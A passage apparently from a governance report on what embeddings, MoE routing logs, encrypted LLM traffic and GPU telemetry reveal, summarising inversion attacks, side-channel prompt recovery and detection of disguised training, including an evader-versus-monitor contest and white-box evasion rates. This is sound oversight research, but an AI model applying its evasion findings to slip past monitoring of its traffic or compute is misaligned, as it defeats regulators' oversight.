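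Vec2vec also needs many embeddings. With 50,000 from the unknown encoder it worked almost as well as with a million, but with 10,000 it matched only about 1% correctly. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) needs much less computation. It groups each set of embeddings into clusters, pairs the clusters by comparing the distances between them, and finds the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. It runs on an ordinary processor with 60,000 samples. Both methods have been shown to work mainly when the two collections contain the same kind of text, and a host can't count on having text that resembles a customer's specialised archive.

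An unfamiliar encoder is therefore weak protection for a large database of ordinary prose. A host can usually still recover the subject and some details, though much less than it could with a familiar encoder.

### Text recovered from a model's routing records

Some numerical by-products other than embeddings also preserve text. Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A log of which experts handled which token is one such by-product, though it contains no words and could easily be mistaken for harmless engineering data.

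In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to predict text from records of which experts a model used for each token. The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and the training data came from running 100 million tokens of web text through it. On new 32-token passages, the decoder identified 91.2% of the tokens, or all but about three per passage. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately identified 63.1%.

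The result is less surprising given how much information the choice of experts can carry. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so a single layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits. Much of this information overlaps between layers, but Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that all 24 layers together carry up to 206 bits per token. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits.

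The attack assumes that the attacker already has the complete routing records and can train on a model of the same family. If a model runs across several companies' machines, a firm hosting part of it could see at least some of those records directly. Anyone else would first have to infer the routing from a signal such as power draw or a chip's performance counters, a step that Nuriyev and Kulp left to other research. Randomly changing some of the records made the decoder less accurate but did not stop it. Token-by-token routing logs would therefore give a regulator something close to the prompts, whereas totals over thousands of requests would reveal far less.

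### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that the right amount of noise cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its previous level while reducing search quality by only 2%. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the reconstruction match the original.

That result depended on an attacker who didn't adapt. Noise disrupts vec2text because it affects both the target embedding and the embedding of each guess, so the corrections start to follow random differences. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only noisy embeddings to train a filter that removes some of the noise, then passed both embeddings through it before comparing them. BLEU rose from 19 to 49 out of 100, compared with 63 without noise. The attacker has to know how strong the noise is, but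 can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

The new attack did especially well on a collection of toxic prompts, scoring 72 with noise and 81 without it. On longer news items it scored only 8 with noise and 10 without, so the length of these texts protected them much more than the noise did.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion recovered nothing meaningful from noisy embeddings that each covered a block of four tokens. But the experiment used a general-purpose inverter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an inverter of that type scored about 1, while their own attack scored 49.

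Heavier noise can give real protection but makes the database useless. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested noise that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. At a fairly strict setting, search quality was at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the only settings that kept search fully useful, an observer could still match at least 99.5% of the noisy embeddings to their originals.

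Secret transformations are less burdensome. If a customer applies the same secret rotation to every embedding, the distances between them stay the same, so search works as before. But an attacker who knows the texts behind some of the embeddings can solve for the rotation. Kurilenko needed about half as many known text-embedding pairs as the embedding has numbers, which is a few hundred for a typical encoder. Secret scaling, in which the customer multiplies every number by the same hidden factor, is weaker still. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can cancel it by rescaling each embedding to a standard length.

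Kurilenko's own design divides the documents into groups and gives each group a different secret rotation. For an attacker without the key, the overlap between recovered and original words fell from 67% to 24%. An attacker with eight known pairs regained much of the lost overlap by also using the part of each embedding that the design leaves readable for searching.

Feng and colleagues replace each document's embeddings in the database with those of several questions the document could answer, which a language model writes. Inverting the question embeddings gave text that scored 0.27 out of 1 for words shared with the document, or 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search remained about as good as without the defence. The questions still reveal what the document is about, which may be all that an overseer wants to know.

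Seputis and Langerak rounded each number in an embedding to 8 bits. On one collection of debating arguments, BLEU fell from 59 to 19 with no loss of search quality, but on a set of short questions it fell only from 36 to 27. They had trained their inverters on unrounded embeddings, so an attacker who trained on rounded ones might recover more.

Encryption that still allows searching would avoid most of these compromises. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), no commercial vector database offers it, and academic versions lose speed or accuracy. One scheme must fetch between 108 and 571 candidates to find the ten best matches reliably.

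### Flagging misuse without recovering the text

An overseer may be able to tell whether a text is harmful without reconstructing it. The strongest results for this approach come from a model's internal states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, ran labelled safe and harmful prompts through a language model and calculated the average internal state for each group at each layer. Their detector measures which average a new prompt's state is closer to, allowing for how much the states normally vary, and combines the results from the most informative layers. It adds less than 0.001% to the computing needed to process the prompt.

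With the best of the four models tested, F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 90% over eight benchmarks and ranged from 74% to 100%. The best of five detectors that read the text itself averaged 89%, so using embeddings instead of the text did not lower F1.

The detector also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so nearly all its alarms would be false if harmful prompts were rare. The F1 scores don't reflect this problem, because harmful prompts are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic.

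Normally, only the party running the model can access these internal states, and it can usually read the prompt anyway. A database host could build something similar by embedding known harmful texts with the customer's encoder and looking for stored embeddings nearby. But the error rates for internal states can't be assumed to apply to this method. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which may make their internal states unusually informative about harm, whereas they train search encoders to place related texts close together.

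The vec2vec experiments give some idea of how well a host could infer a text's subject from its embedding. Jha and colleagues compared the embeddings of hospital records with those of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten nearest descriptions was correct. The success rate was between 76% and 100% when the same known encoder had produced both sets of embeddings, but between 9% and 36% when the record embeddings had been translated from an encoder with a different underlying design. When tweets were sorted into 19 topics, the nearest topic was right only 24% to 34% of the time, even with a known encoder. These tests didn't use a classifier trained on labelled examples, which would probably do better.

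Intent is harder to infer from an embedding than topic. An embedding depends only on the text, so two people who type the same question for opposite reasons produce identical embeddings. Even when the wording differs, the embeddings may be similar. Instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium and instructions for detecting it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so an encoder built for search will probably place them close together. Clues to intent may also lie in the order of someone's questions or in who is asking, and an embedding of a single text includes neither.

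### What a database host could conclude

Stored embeddings reveal more about what text a customer has indexed than about how the customer uses it. A host might find thousands of embeddings that resemble phishing emails. A criminal might be using those emails as models for new messages, but a bank's fraud team might keep the same collection to recognise attacks. In either case, the embeddings show the host that the emails were indexed, but not what happened after someone retrieved one.

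The look-ups reveal more about use. Each one is normally the embedding of a question, and questions are short, which makes them easier to recover from their embeddings. In a test on Quora questions averaging 16 tokens, Morris and colleagues recovered 66% exactly. A host that logged look-ups could therefore learn much of what a company's staff were asking, though it wouldn't see the model's answers or what anyone did with them.

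Text recovered in this way can be unusually good evidence, because a host that knows the encoder can embed the text and compare the result with the stored embedding. Different texts almost never share an embedding, so Morris and colleagues treat a perfect match as showing that the text is the original. A near match is much weaker evidence. Their reconstructed hospital notes had an average embedding similarity to the originals of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, yet about three-quarters contained an error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one method produced texts with an average similarity of 0.96 that shared almost no sequences of words with the originals. An accusation that depends on a name, a date or a dose would need a perfect match.

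Inversion rarely recovers long texts exactly. Companies usually split documents into passages before embedding them, but the passages often run to hundreds of tokens. At 128 tokens, the original vec2text results had a word overlap of roughly 50% to 65%, and the reproducibility study found less. That is enough to identify the subject and many of the terms, but the host can't tell which details are right. With an unknown encoder, recovery is less accurate, and the host can't check the recovered text by embedding it and comparing the result with the original embedding.

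Customers can also alter the embeddings before the host receives them. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) describes a design in which the customer embeds each question with a private encoder and applies a secret mapping, so the host receives only an approximation of what its own encoder would have produced. The embeddings would look much the same whether the customer was a hospital protecting its patients' privacy or a criminal avoiding detection.

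A host could verify more if it had the power to demand a few documents. It could pick stored embeddings at random, ask the customer for the text behind each one, and embed those texts itself. If the customer had agreed to use a known encoder without noise, an invented text would be very unlikely to match the stored embedding. The customer could still keep its incriminating documents in another database.

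## What encrypted traffic shows about prompts, models and agents

An internet provider that carries a company's calls to an AI model sees only the sizes, directions and timings of encrypted packets, not the text or an embedding of it. Most services encrypt this traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard web browsers use for secure connections. Researchers draw conclusions from AI traffic without breaking the encryption.

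TLS reveals the size of a message because its usual ciphers produce output as long as the original plus a small fixed overhead. Anyone who knows the overhead can subtract it to get the original length.

### Why streamed answers leak more than web pages

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and many chat services send each token immediately so that the user can start reading. A 300-token answer may therefore arrive as 300 small messages, and the size of each message reveals the length of a word or part of a word. By contrast, a web server usually has a page's files ready before it sends them and fills most packets to the limit, so an observer learns roughly how big each file is.

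*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's chatbot, which wrapped each token in 102 bytes of fixed data. DeepSeek's model splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so an observer who subtracts 102 bytes from each packet's size gets the token lengths, 5 and 7. OpenAI's GPT models split the same word into three tokens, with lengths of 2, 3 and 7.

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths, so the lengths alone don't determine the text. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) treated this as a translation problem in *What Was Your Prompt?*. They trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences, gave it the surrounding sentences as context, and tuned it on the writing style of the assistant they were attacking. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistant's responses and identified the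 topic of 55%.

Timing leaks information too, as Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024). Providers often speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which the model checks quick guesses at the next few tokens all at once. The guesses are right more often when the text is predictable, so predictable text arrives faster. Each token often takes a fraction of a second, which is long enough for an observer to measure these differences across the internet.

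### Finding one topic among 10,000 conversations

Picking out the conversations on one sensitive subject is a more realistic task for an overseer, who would rarely need the full text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried this on 28 commercial models in *Whisper Leak*, with the legality of money laundering as the subject. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to every model 100 times. For background, they added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies and tested them on 20 versions the classifiers had not seen.

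Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% because nearly half the test conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or count 17 models above 98%, but their results table has 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. One of Amazon's Nova models had the lowest score, 71%. For the most exposed models, most of the useful information came from packet sizes.

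Half the test conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic, so the results were also projected to a stream with 10,000 conversations on other topics for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. Taken at face value, this means an internet provider could catch a fifth of the conversations on the target topic without flagging any others.

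The rest of that table suggests how much evidence lies behind the 100%. At 10,000 to one, the precision formula becomes:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

McDonald and Bar Or don't state how many background conversations they kept for testing. If it was a fifth of the 11,716, or about 2,343, then whole numbers of false alarms reproduce several of the table's figures:

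| Recall | False alarms among 2,343 | Precision at 10,000 to one | Models with this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 | 10.5% | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.8% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.3% | 4 |

A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 tries. One false alarm would have cut the precision to 4.5% at 20% recall. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in that many tries is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.128%, or about 13 false alarms for every 10,000 innocent conversations. At 20% recall, the test result is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%.

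The test would need about 150,000 innocent conversations, with no false alarms among them, to show with the same confidence that even half the alarms would be real. McDonald and Bar Or's largest collection for a single model held 121,111 conversations, including those on money laundering.

These calculations are reconstructed from the published figures and are not McDonald and Bar Or's. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their own projections "extrapolate from test set performance to extreme imbalance" and should be read conservatively. They also expect a real attacker to do better in some respects, with more training data, longer conversations and several conversations from the same person.

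The choice of questions probably helped the classifiers. The Quora questions are about topics like rainbows and coding bootcamps, but real traffic would include questions about tax evasion and bank compliance, whose answers may look much more like answers to the target questions. Most of the target questions also in effect ask whether money laundering is illegal. Someone who wanted help laundering money would ask something else, and might get a refusal with quite a different traffic pattern.

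### Recognising the model and the kind of request

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering and what kind of task it is doing, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, for 60,000 interactions in total. The prompts fell into six categories, including code generation, mathematical reasoning and "adversarial requests". A second dataset covered 2,838 jobs done by teams of AI agents.

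Their abstract reports 97.7% accuracy for identifying the model, 76.7% for the category of prompt and up to 90.7% for the agents' task. The detailed results are lower, at 95.7%, 67.4% and 85% to 86% respectively. All are far above chance, which is 10% for the models and the agents' tasks and 17% for the prompt categories.

The model was easiest to recognise because each one streamed its answers in characteristic bursts. Even two models built on the same base were distinguishable. Accuracy was still 92% with 20 candidate models instead of ten. However, adding standard instructions before and after each prompt cut accuracy from 93% to 70%. Pouryousef and colleagues note that the fingerprint comes from the whole serving system, so it might change if a provider changed its software.

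The prompt categories were harder to tell apart, and part of the apparent success came from differences in prompt length. A typical request was 1,388 bytes in one category and under 300 in the others, so a classifier that saw only the requests was right 52% of the time. The 67.4% figure comes from a classifier that saw only the replies and so could not use the size of the requests.

Adversarial requests are the relevant category for detecting misuse. The paper's results identify categories only by number, but if the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the categories, the classifier had 66.4% precision and 71.2% recall on adversarial requests. Since the six categories were equally common, those figures imply it wrongly flagged about 7% of the other requests as adversarial. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were adversarial, about 1% of flagged requests would be adversarial.

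Even that estimate rests on ten adversarial prompts and 50 others. Sending each prompt 1,000 times across the ten models shows how consistent the results are for those prompts, but little about untested ones. The test was also closed-world, so the classifier wasn't tested on requests outside that set, such as one for a recipe or a cover letter. And because the models ran on the researchers' own server, the results don't reflect any protection a commercial provider might add.

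### Reconstructing whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues went further and tried to recover both sides of a conversation. They began with topics, using medical questions with ten possible diagnoses and legal questions about ten types of contract clause. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. This is how often their classifier's first choice was correct:

| Service | Medical | Legal |
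|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek through its programming interface | 94% | 89% |
| A separate chatbot built on a GPT model | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o through its programming interface | 73% | 81% |

The programming interfaces leaked less because they often put several tokens in a packet, which hides the length of each one. Expanding the legal test to 100 types of clause made little difference. The first guess was correct 92% of the time for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% of the time for the interface.

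To recover the text, the attacker first sends thousands of similar prompts to the same application and records each conversation with its traffic. The attacker then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic patterns are most similar to the victim's. A language model writes a new answer on the same subject, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets. A second model uses that answer to guess the prompt. The attacker submits the guesses to the application, checks which one produces traffic closest to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

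The attack succeeded on about 95% of conversations, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted any recovered text at least 50% similar to the original as a success. The medical prompts followed a template, and the recorded prompts that the attack retrieved already had a semantic similarity of 0.94 to the victim's before any reconstruction. The finished guesses scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Reconstruction did improve the guesses for legal answers, raising character-level similarity from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the service.

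An observer who reconstructs a conversation from encrypted traffic can't confirm it by checking it against the packets, because different conversations can produce identical packets. "Diabetes" and "migraine" both have eight letters, so a reconstruction with the wrong illness could still fit. By contrast, a host that recovers text from an embedding can embed its guess and compare the two, and a perfect match comes close to proof.

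### What agents add

An AI agent works in steps. It calls a model, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, and calls the model again with the result. Its traffic has more structure than a chat's. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings in which an agent that drew pictures sent a short description, paused, and then produced a large burst of data, while plain conversation gave a fairly even flow.

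AgentPrint divides traffic into short intervals and counts the packets and bytes in each. It distinguished five kinds of agent activity with 94% accuracy and identified 50 individual agents with an F1 of 0.866. When the test also included agents absent from its training data, its median F1 stayed above 0.80.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from a record of the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. Random guessing would achieve 25% if the groups were equally common. For 49 real people, the method scored 69.1% based on their usage preferences, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample was so small.

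Identifying which agent someone uses does not establish whether they are misusing it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents doing 17 legitimate tasks and three abusive ones: attacking a website, writing malicious code and escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). All 13 existing traffic-analysis methods they tested were more than 90% accurate, but labelling every case harmless would have been 90.4% accurate, because only 20 of the 209 test cases were malicious. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half the malicious cases.

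Attacks on websites were the easiest to spot, because the agent's scans and break-in attempts crossed the network. Four of the methods caught nearly all of these attacks and none of the other two kinds. From outside, writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code, because the model calls and pauses are similar and the difference is in the encrypted text.

Some methods did better. Deep Fingerprinting, originally built to recognise websites visited through Tor, caught 17 of the 20 malicious cases and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. At those rates, if one agent session in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7% of the method's alarms would be correct. Li and colleagues also drew their training and test cases from the same 20 tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect abusive tasks that weren't in its training data.

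Classifiers can also lose accuracy when agents change how they work together. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier using traffic from just one agent in a team could identify the team's task 67% to 78% of the time. But when they trained the classifier on teams that reported to a central planner and tested it on teams whose members all talked to one another, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

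All these studies assume that the observer already knows the traffic comes from an AI system, which can be uncertain in practice. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how companies could find agents that staff run without approval. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that connects to a remote service and runs commands in the same way. On a small test bench, two detection rules that used only behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also considers which service a program connects to, flagged none. However, it runs on the user's computer and uses information that a network operator doesn't have, such as which program opened a connection.

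### What padding, batching and dummy packets change

To protect users, providers can pad each message with random text so that its size no longer matches the token's length. They can also send several tokens at once (batching) or mix dummy messages in with the real ones (packet injection). Packet injection produced two to three times as much traffic in the design that McDonald and Bar Or tested.

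They measured each defence on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the attack worked well and the defences worked poorly:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's version of the service) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Even small reductions like these could matter a great deal when the target topic is rare. Among the models without added defences, projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3% or less for the five that scored between 89% and 94%, and 100% for all those that scored above 97%. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. For most of the other models they tried, batches of five tokens gave much better protection than the table suggests.

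Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that padding hid token lengths, so an attacker could see only the number of tokens in each group. This reduced the attacker's accuracy at identifying topics to roughly chance for the GPT services. Accuracy remained at 54% to 73% for DeepSeek, because that model generates several tokens at a time when the text is predictable. In simulations, adding one dummy packet for every five real ones left accuracy at about 90% or higher in four of six tests. Accuracy fell below 40% in all six only when there were as many dummy packets as real ones.

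Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies' applications, introduced padding in 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues' work. After McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers, OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used padding. Other providers declined or never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for reasons unrelated to privacy. All the Whisper Leak results predate the fixes and concern models that newer ones have overtaken.

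Padding and batching don't always protect a reply all the way to the user. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used both in their own chatbots in 2025, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. But many companies build a chatbot on somebody else's model. Their software receives the padded or batched reply, removes the protection and streams the tokens to the user one by one, so an internet provider between the chatbot and the user sees the length of every token.

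Traffic is an unreliable source for an overseer because a provider can change its streaming format at any time to protect its customers. A classifier that worked before the change may then stop working without any sign that it has.

### What an operator could responsibly claim

A network operator observing a single conversation can usually tell when a device exchanged data with a particular AI provider and how much data passed in each direction. This can fail because, as Canale and Soulis note, many AI services share delivery networks with unrelated websites, and some users reach a model through a relay with an innocuous name. If the operator has recent recordings of traffic from the likely models, it may also be able to tell which one probably answered.

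Whether the operator can infer a conversation's topic depends on how many topics are plausible. If a customer uses an unprotected medical chatbot and the operator has trained on that same chatbot, its best guess at the diagnosis could well be right. If the customer uses a general assistant and the operator is looking for a subject that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, the evidence can't establish that a flagged conversation is more likely than not to be about that subject. At most, a flag might justify asking the customer a question.

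Months of traffic from one user are more informative, because a real interest should keep setting off alarms, while false alarms should be scattered. Suppose a detector has 20% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which the Whisper Leak test can't rule out. Someone with 1,000 innocent conversations has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so a single alarm is very weak evidence of a real interest. Only about 0.4% of such users would set off five or more, but that is still about 3,700 innocent people in every million.

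The real number would probably be higher, because errors tend to repeat. A compliance officer at a bank might discuss money laundering rules every day and set off the detector far more often than the average user. The operator also has to work out which conversations belong to the same person, which is difficult when a household or an office shares a connection, whereas a model provider's account records already link them. After months, the operator could reasonably claim that somebody on the connection regularly uses, for example, a coding agent. It could perhaps suggest a few likely occupations, but these guesses about a private person would be wrong in a large minority of cases.

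Claims about a whole population can tolerate errors in individual cases, provided the operator knows how often they occur. If a detector flags a share q of all conversations, the true share of the target kind is:

true share = (q − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For adversarial requests, the detector had a recall of 71.2% and a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. If it flagged 10% of a network's AI conversations, correcting for these error rates would give an estimate that 4.4% were adversarial. But if the false-positive rate on real traffic was 10%, the same result would be consistent with no adversarial conversations. The method therefore suits estimating how much AI traffic involves a common activity, such as coding, but works badly for rare ones, such as serious misuse.

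An operator could also report trends, such as a doubling of traffic to AI services over a year, without inferring any content. But these totals would leave out some use. Canale and Soulis point out that monitoring a company's network does not capture traffic from a laptop connected elsewhere, and that a model running on the user's own machine sends no traffic.

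## Whether GPU readings can tell training from other work

A cloud host, unlike a network operator, can see how hard its chips are working from one second to the next. Those readings may show whether a customer is training a model or only running one. The distinction matters because most rules on computing power apply to training. Billing records set an upper limit on the number of operations a customer could have run, but a customer whose total exceeds a reporting threshold may have used it all to answer users' questions, in which case it had nothing to report.

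The emphasis on training is partly for convenience. Methods for directly judging whether a model is safe are immature, so Scher and Thiergart use the size of its pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, as a rough proxy for its danger. They add that future agreements may also need to cover inference (running a finished model) and later stages of training.

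### How training differs from inference

Training repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers and the model predicts each next token.
2. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
3. In the weight update, the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

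Training needs a backward pass as well as the forward pass used in inference, so it takes about three times as much computation for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint, because an operator can move the extra work around but can't train the model without doing it.

Training on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running the same model on three million, so a host that doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed can't tell the two apart from the amount of arithmetic alone. Energy use is only a rough guide to the amount of arithmetic, because the energy each operation needs varies with the number format and where the chip fetches the data from. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that in the worst case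 a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden computation larger than the machine's declared capacity.

The pattern of readings over time is more revealing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update was the most recognisable part of training on a single GPU. The update consists mostly of moving data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw drops briefly. When many GPUs train a model together, they also alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A server answering users lacks this regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times.

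A snapshot of a GPU's activity isn't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic a GPU did for each byte it fetched from memory in 286 setups that weren't training. In 101 of them, the figure fell within the range for training. Language models processing a prompt came especially close, because that stage also keeps the arithmetic units busy. Generating the answer is different, because those units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

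### What nine ordinary readings can show

Rahman and Tajdari built their detector on nine readings that NVIDIA's standard monitoring software provides for all its recent GPUs. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data moves in and out. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the customer's job, and they include no code, training data or weights.

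The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 were workloads such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

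The classifier labeled 98.2% of the test windows correctly, with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. None of these windows came from runs it had trained on, but many came from repeats of those runs, since each kind of work ran about nine times on average. A stricter test held out every run of one kind of undisguised work at a time. Accuracy still averaged 97.6%, so the classifier had learned more than the particular programs in its training data.

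The results also carried over to unfamiliar chips. A classifier trained on eight types of GPU was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. But when Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on only one type of consumer graphics card, it often classified fewer than half the windows correctly on data-centre chips.

The 3.06% false-positive rate looks odd because the innocent runs were not disguised, and the reported accuracy on new runs of undisguised work is 100%. Most likely, a classifier that has learned to recognize disguised training also flags some ordinary inference.

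*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found a similar trade-off in two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The classifier trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training was hidden beside inference, but it also flagged every window in which the GPU was only reading prompts. The classifier trained without disguised examples flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely.

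### Five rounds between monitor and evader

Rahman and Tajdari produced the disguised runs in a five-round contest. In each round, they first acted as the evader, devising new ways to make training look like something else, and then as the monitor, retraining the classifier on the results. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every further run that used it. A real overseer is unlikely to have labelled examples of a disguise that works, so the detection rates for unseen disguises are more useful:

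| Round | Classifier from before the round | Retrained classifier, tested on a disguise it hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Training on some disguises helped the classifier recognise others, and by the fourth round the evader had little success against the retrained version. In the fifth round, the evader could examine the classifier's inner workings, and average detection of unseen disguises fell to 43% for one family and 87% for another. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. They have released their classifier for other researchers to attack, so a regulator that adopted the method would need to keep its own version secret.

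Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to detect. The GPUs have to exchange results, and that traffic affects the readings in ways that are hard to disguise on every GPU at once. This is encouraging for enforcing rules on frontier models, because nobody can train one on a single GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitor has the advantage over an evader. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy across all the unseen disguises. But an evader would pick the disguise that worked best and could practise it on its own chips, so the classifier would probably do worse than that against a careful opponent.

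The cost of disguising training is a better argument for their conclusion. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, which used an external current probe, four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A 69% cut makes a run take more than three times as long, which is very expensive if the run already costs tens of millions of dollars.

### If one job in 1,000 is forbidden training

Suppose a data centre has told a regulator that it only runs finished models, so any training there is forbidden, and that one job in 1,000 is training anyway. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are forbidden. If the classifier's error rates held for whole jobs, it would flag about 99 of these and about 3,057 of the 99,900 innocent ones:

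precision = 99 / (99 + 3,057) ≈ 3%

About 97 of every 100 alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari's own precision was 97.4%, but their figures imply that slightly more than half of their windows were training.

On a shared cloud, the classifier would also flag lawful training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, describe six months of jobs on a cluster of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Training accounted for 19.5% of the jobs. If one job in 1,000 there were forbidden training, then out of 100,000 jobs the classifier would flag about 99 forbidden training jobs, 19,200 lawful ones and 2,500 jobs that weren't training. Fewer than one in 200 flagged jobs would be a breach, even though most of them would be training.

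Job size can rule out many of these flags. The largest generative-AI job that Li and colleagues describe used more than 2,000 GPUs and over 800,000 GPU-hours. Even if each GPU performed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of NVIDIA's H100 at low precision, 800,000 GPU-hours would total about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well under a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US order. Under such a rule, a host could therefore use billing records to clear almost any single job on that cluster, but it would have to add up jobs that might be parts of one run. Alibaba's cluster probably did not host the largest runs, because companies usually pre-train their biggest models on dedicated clusters, which the data exclude.

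A host could also set a stricter threshold for flagging a job. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, half the alarms in the first example would be real, but Rahman and Tajdari's data couldn't have demonstrated a rate that low. Even if none of their 537 innocent runs had been flagged, the upper bound on the rate would have been about 0.6% by the rule of three. Those runs covered only about 60 kinds of work. If errors depend mainly on the kind of work, the effective sample is closer to 60, and having no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 5%.

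### Why repeated readings of one job add less than they seem to

Real jobs last much longer than one 30-second window. The median at Alibaba was five hours, which gives a host hundreds of windows to examine. The host can't treat a single flagged window as an alarm. At a 3.06% false-positive rate, an hour-long job that should raise no flags would have a 98% chance of raising at least one, if the errors were independent. Requiring several flags in a row avoids this problem.

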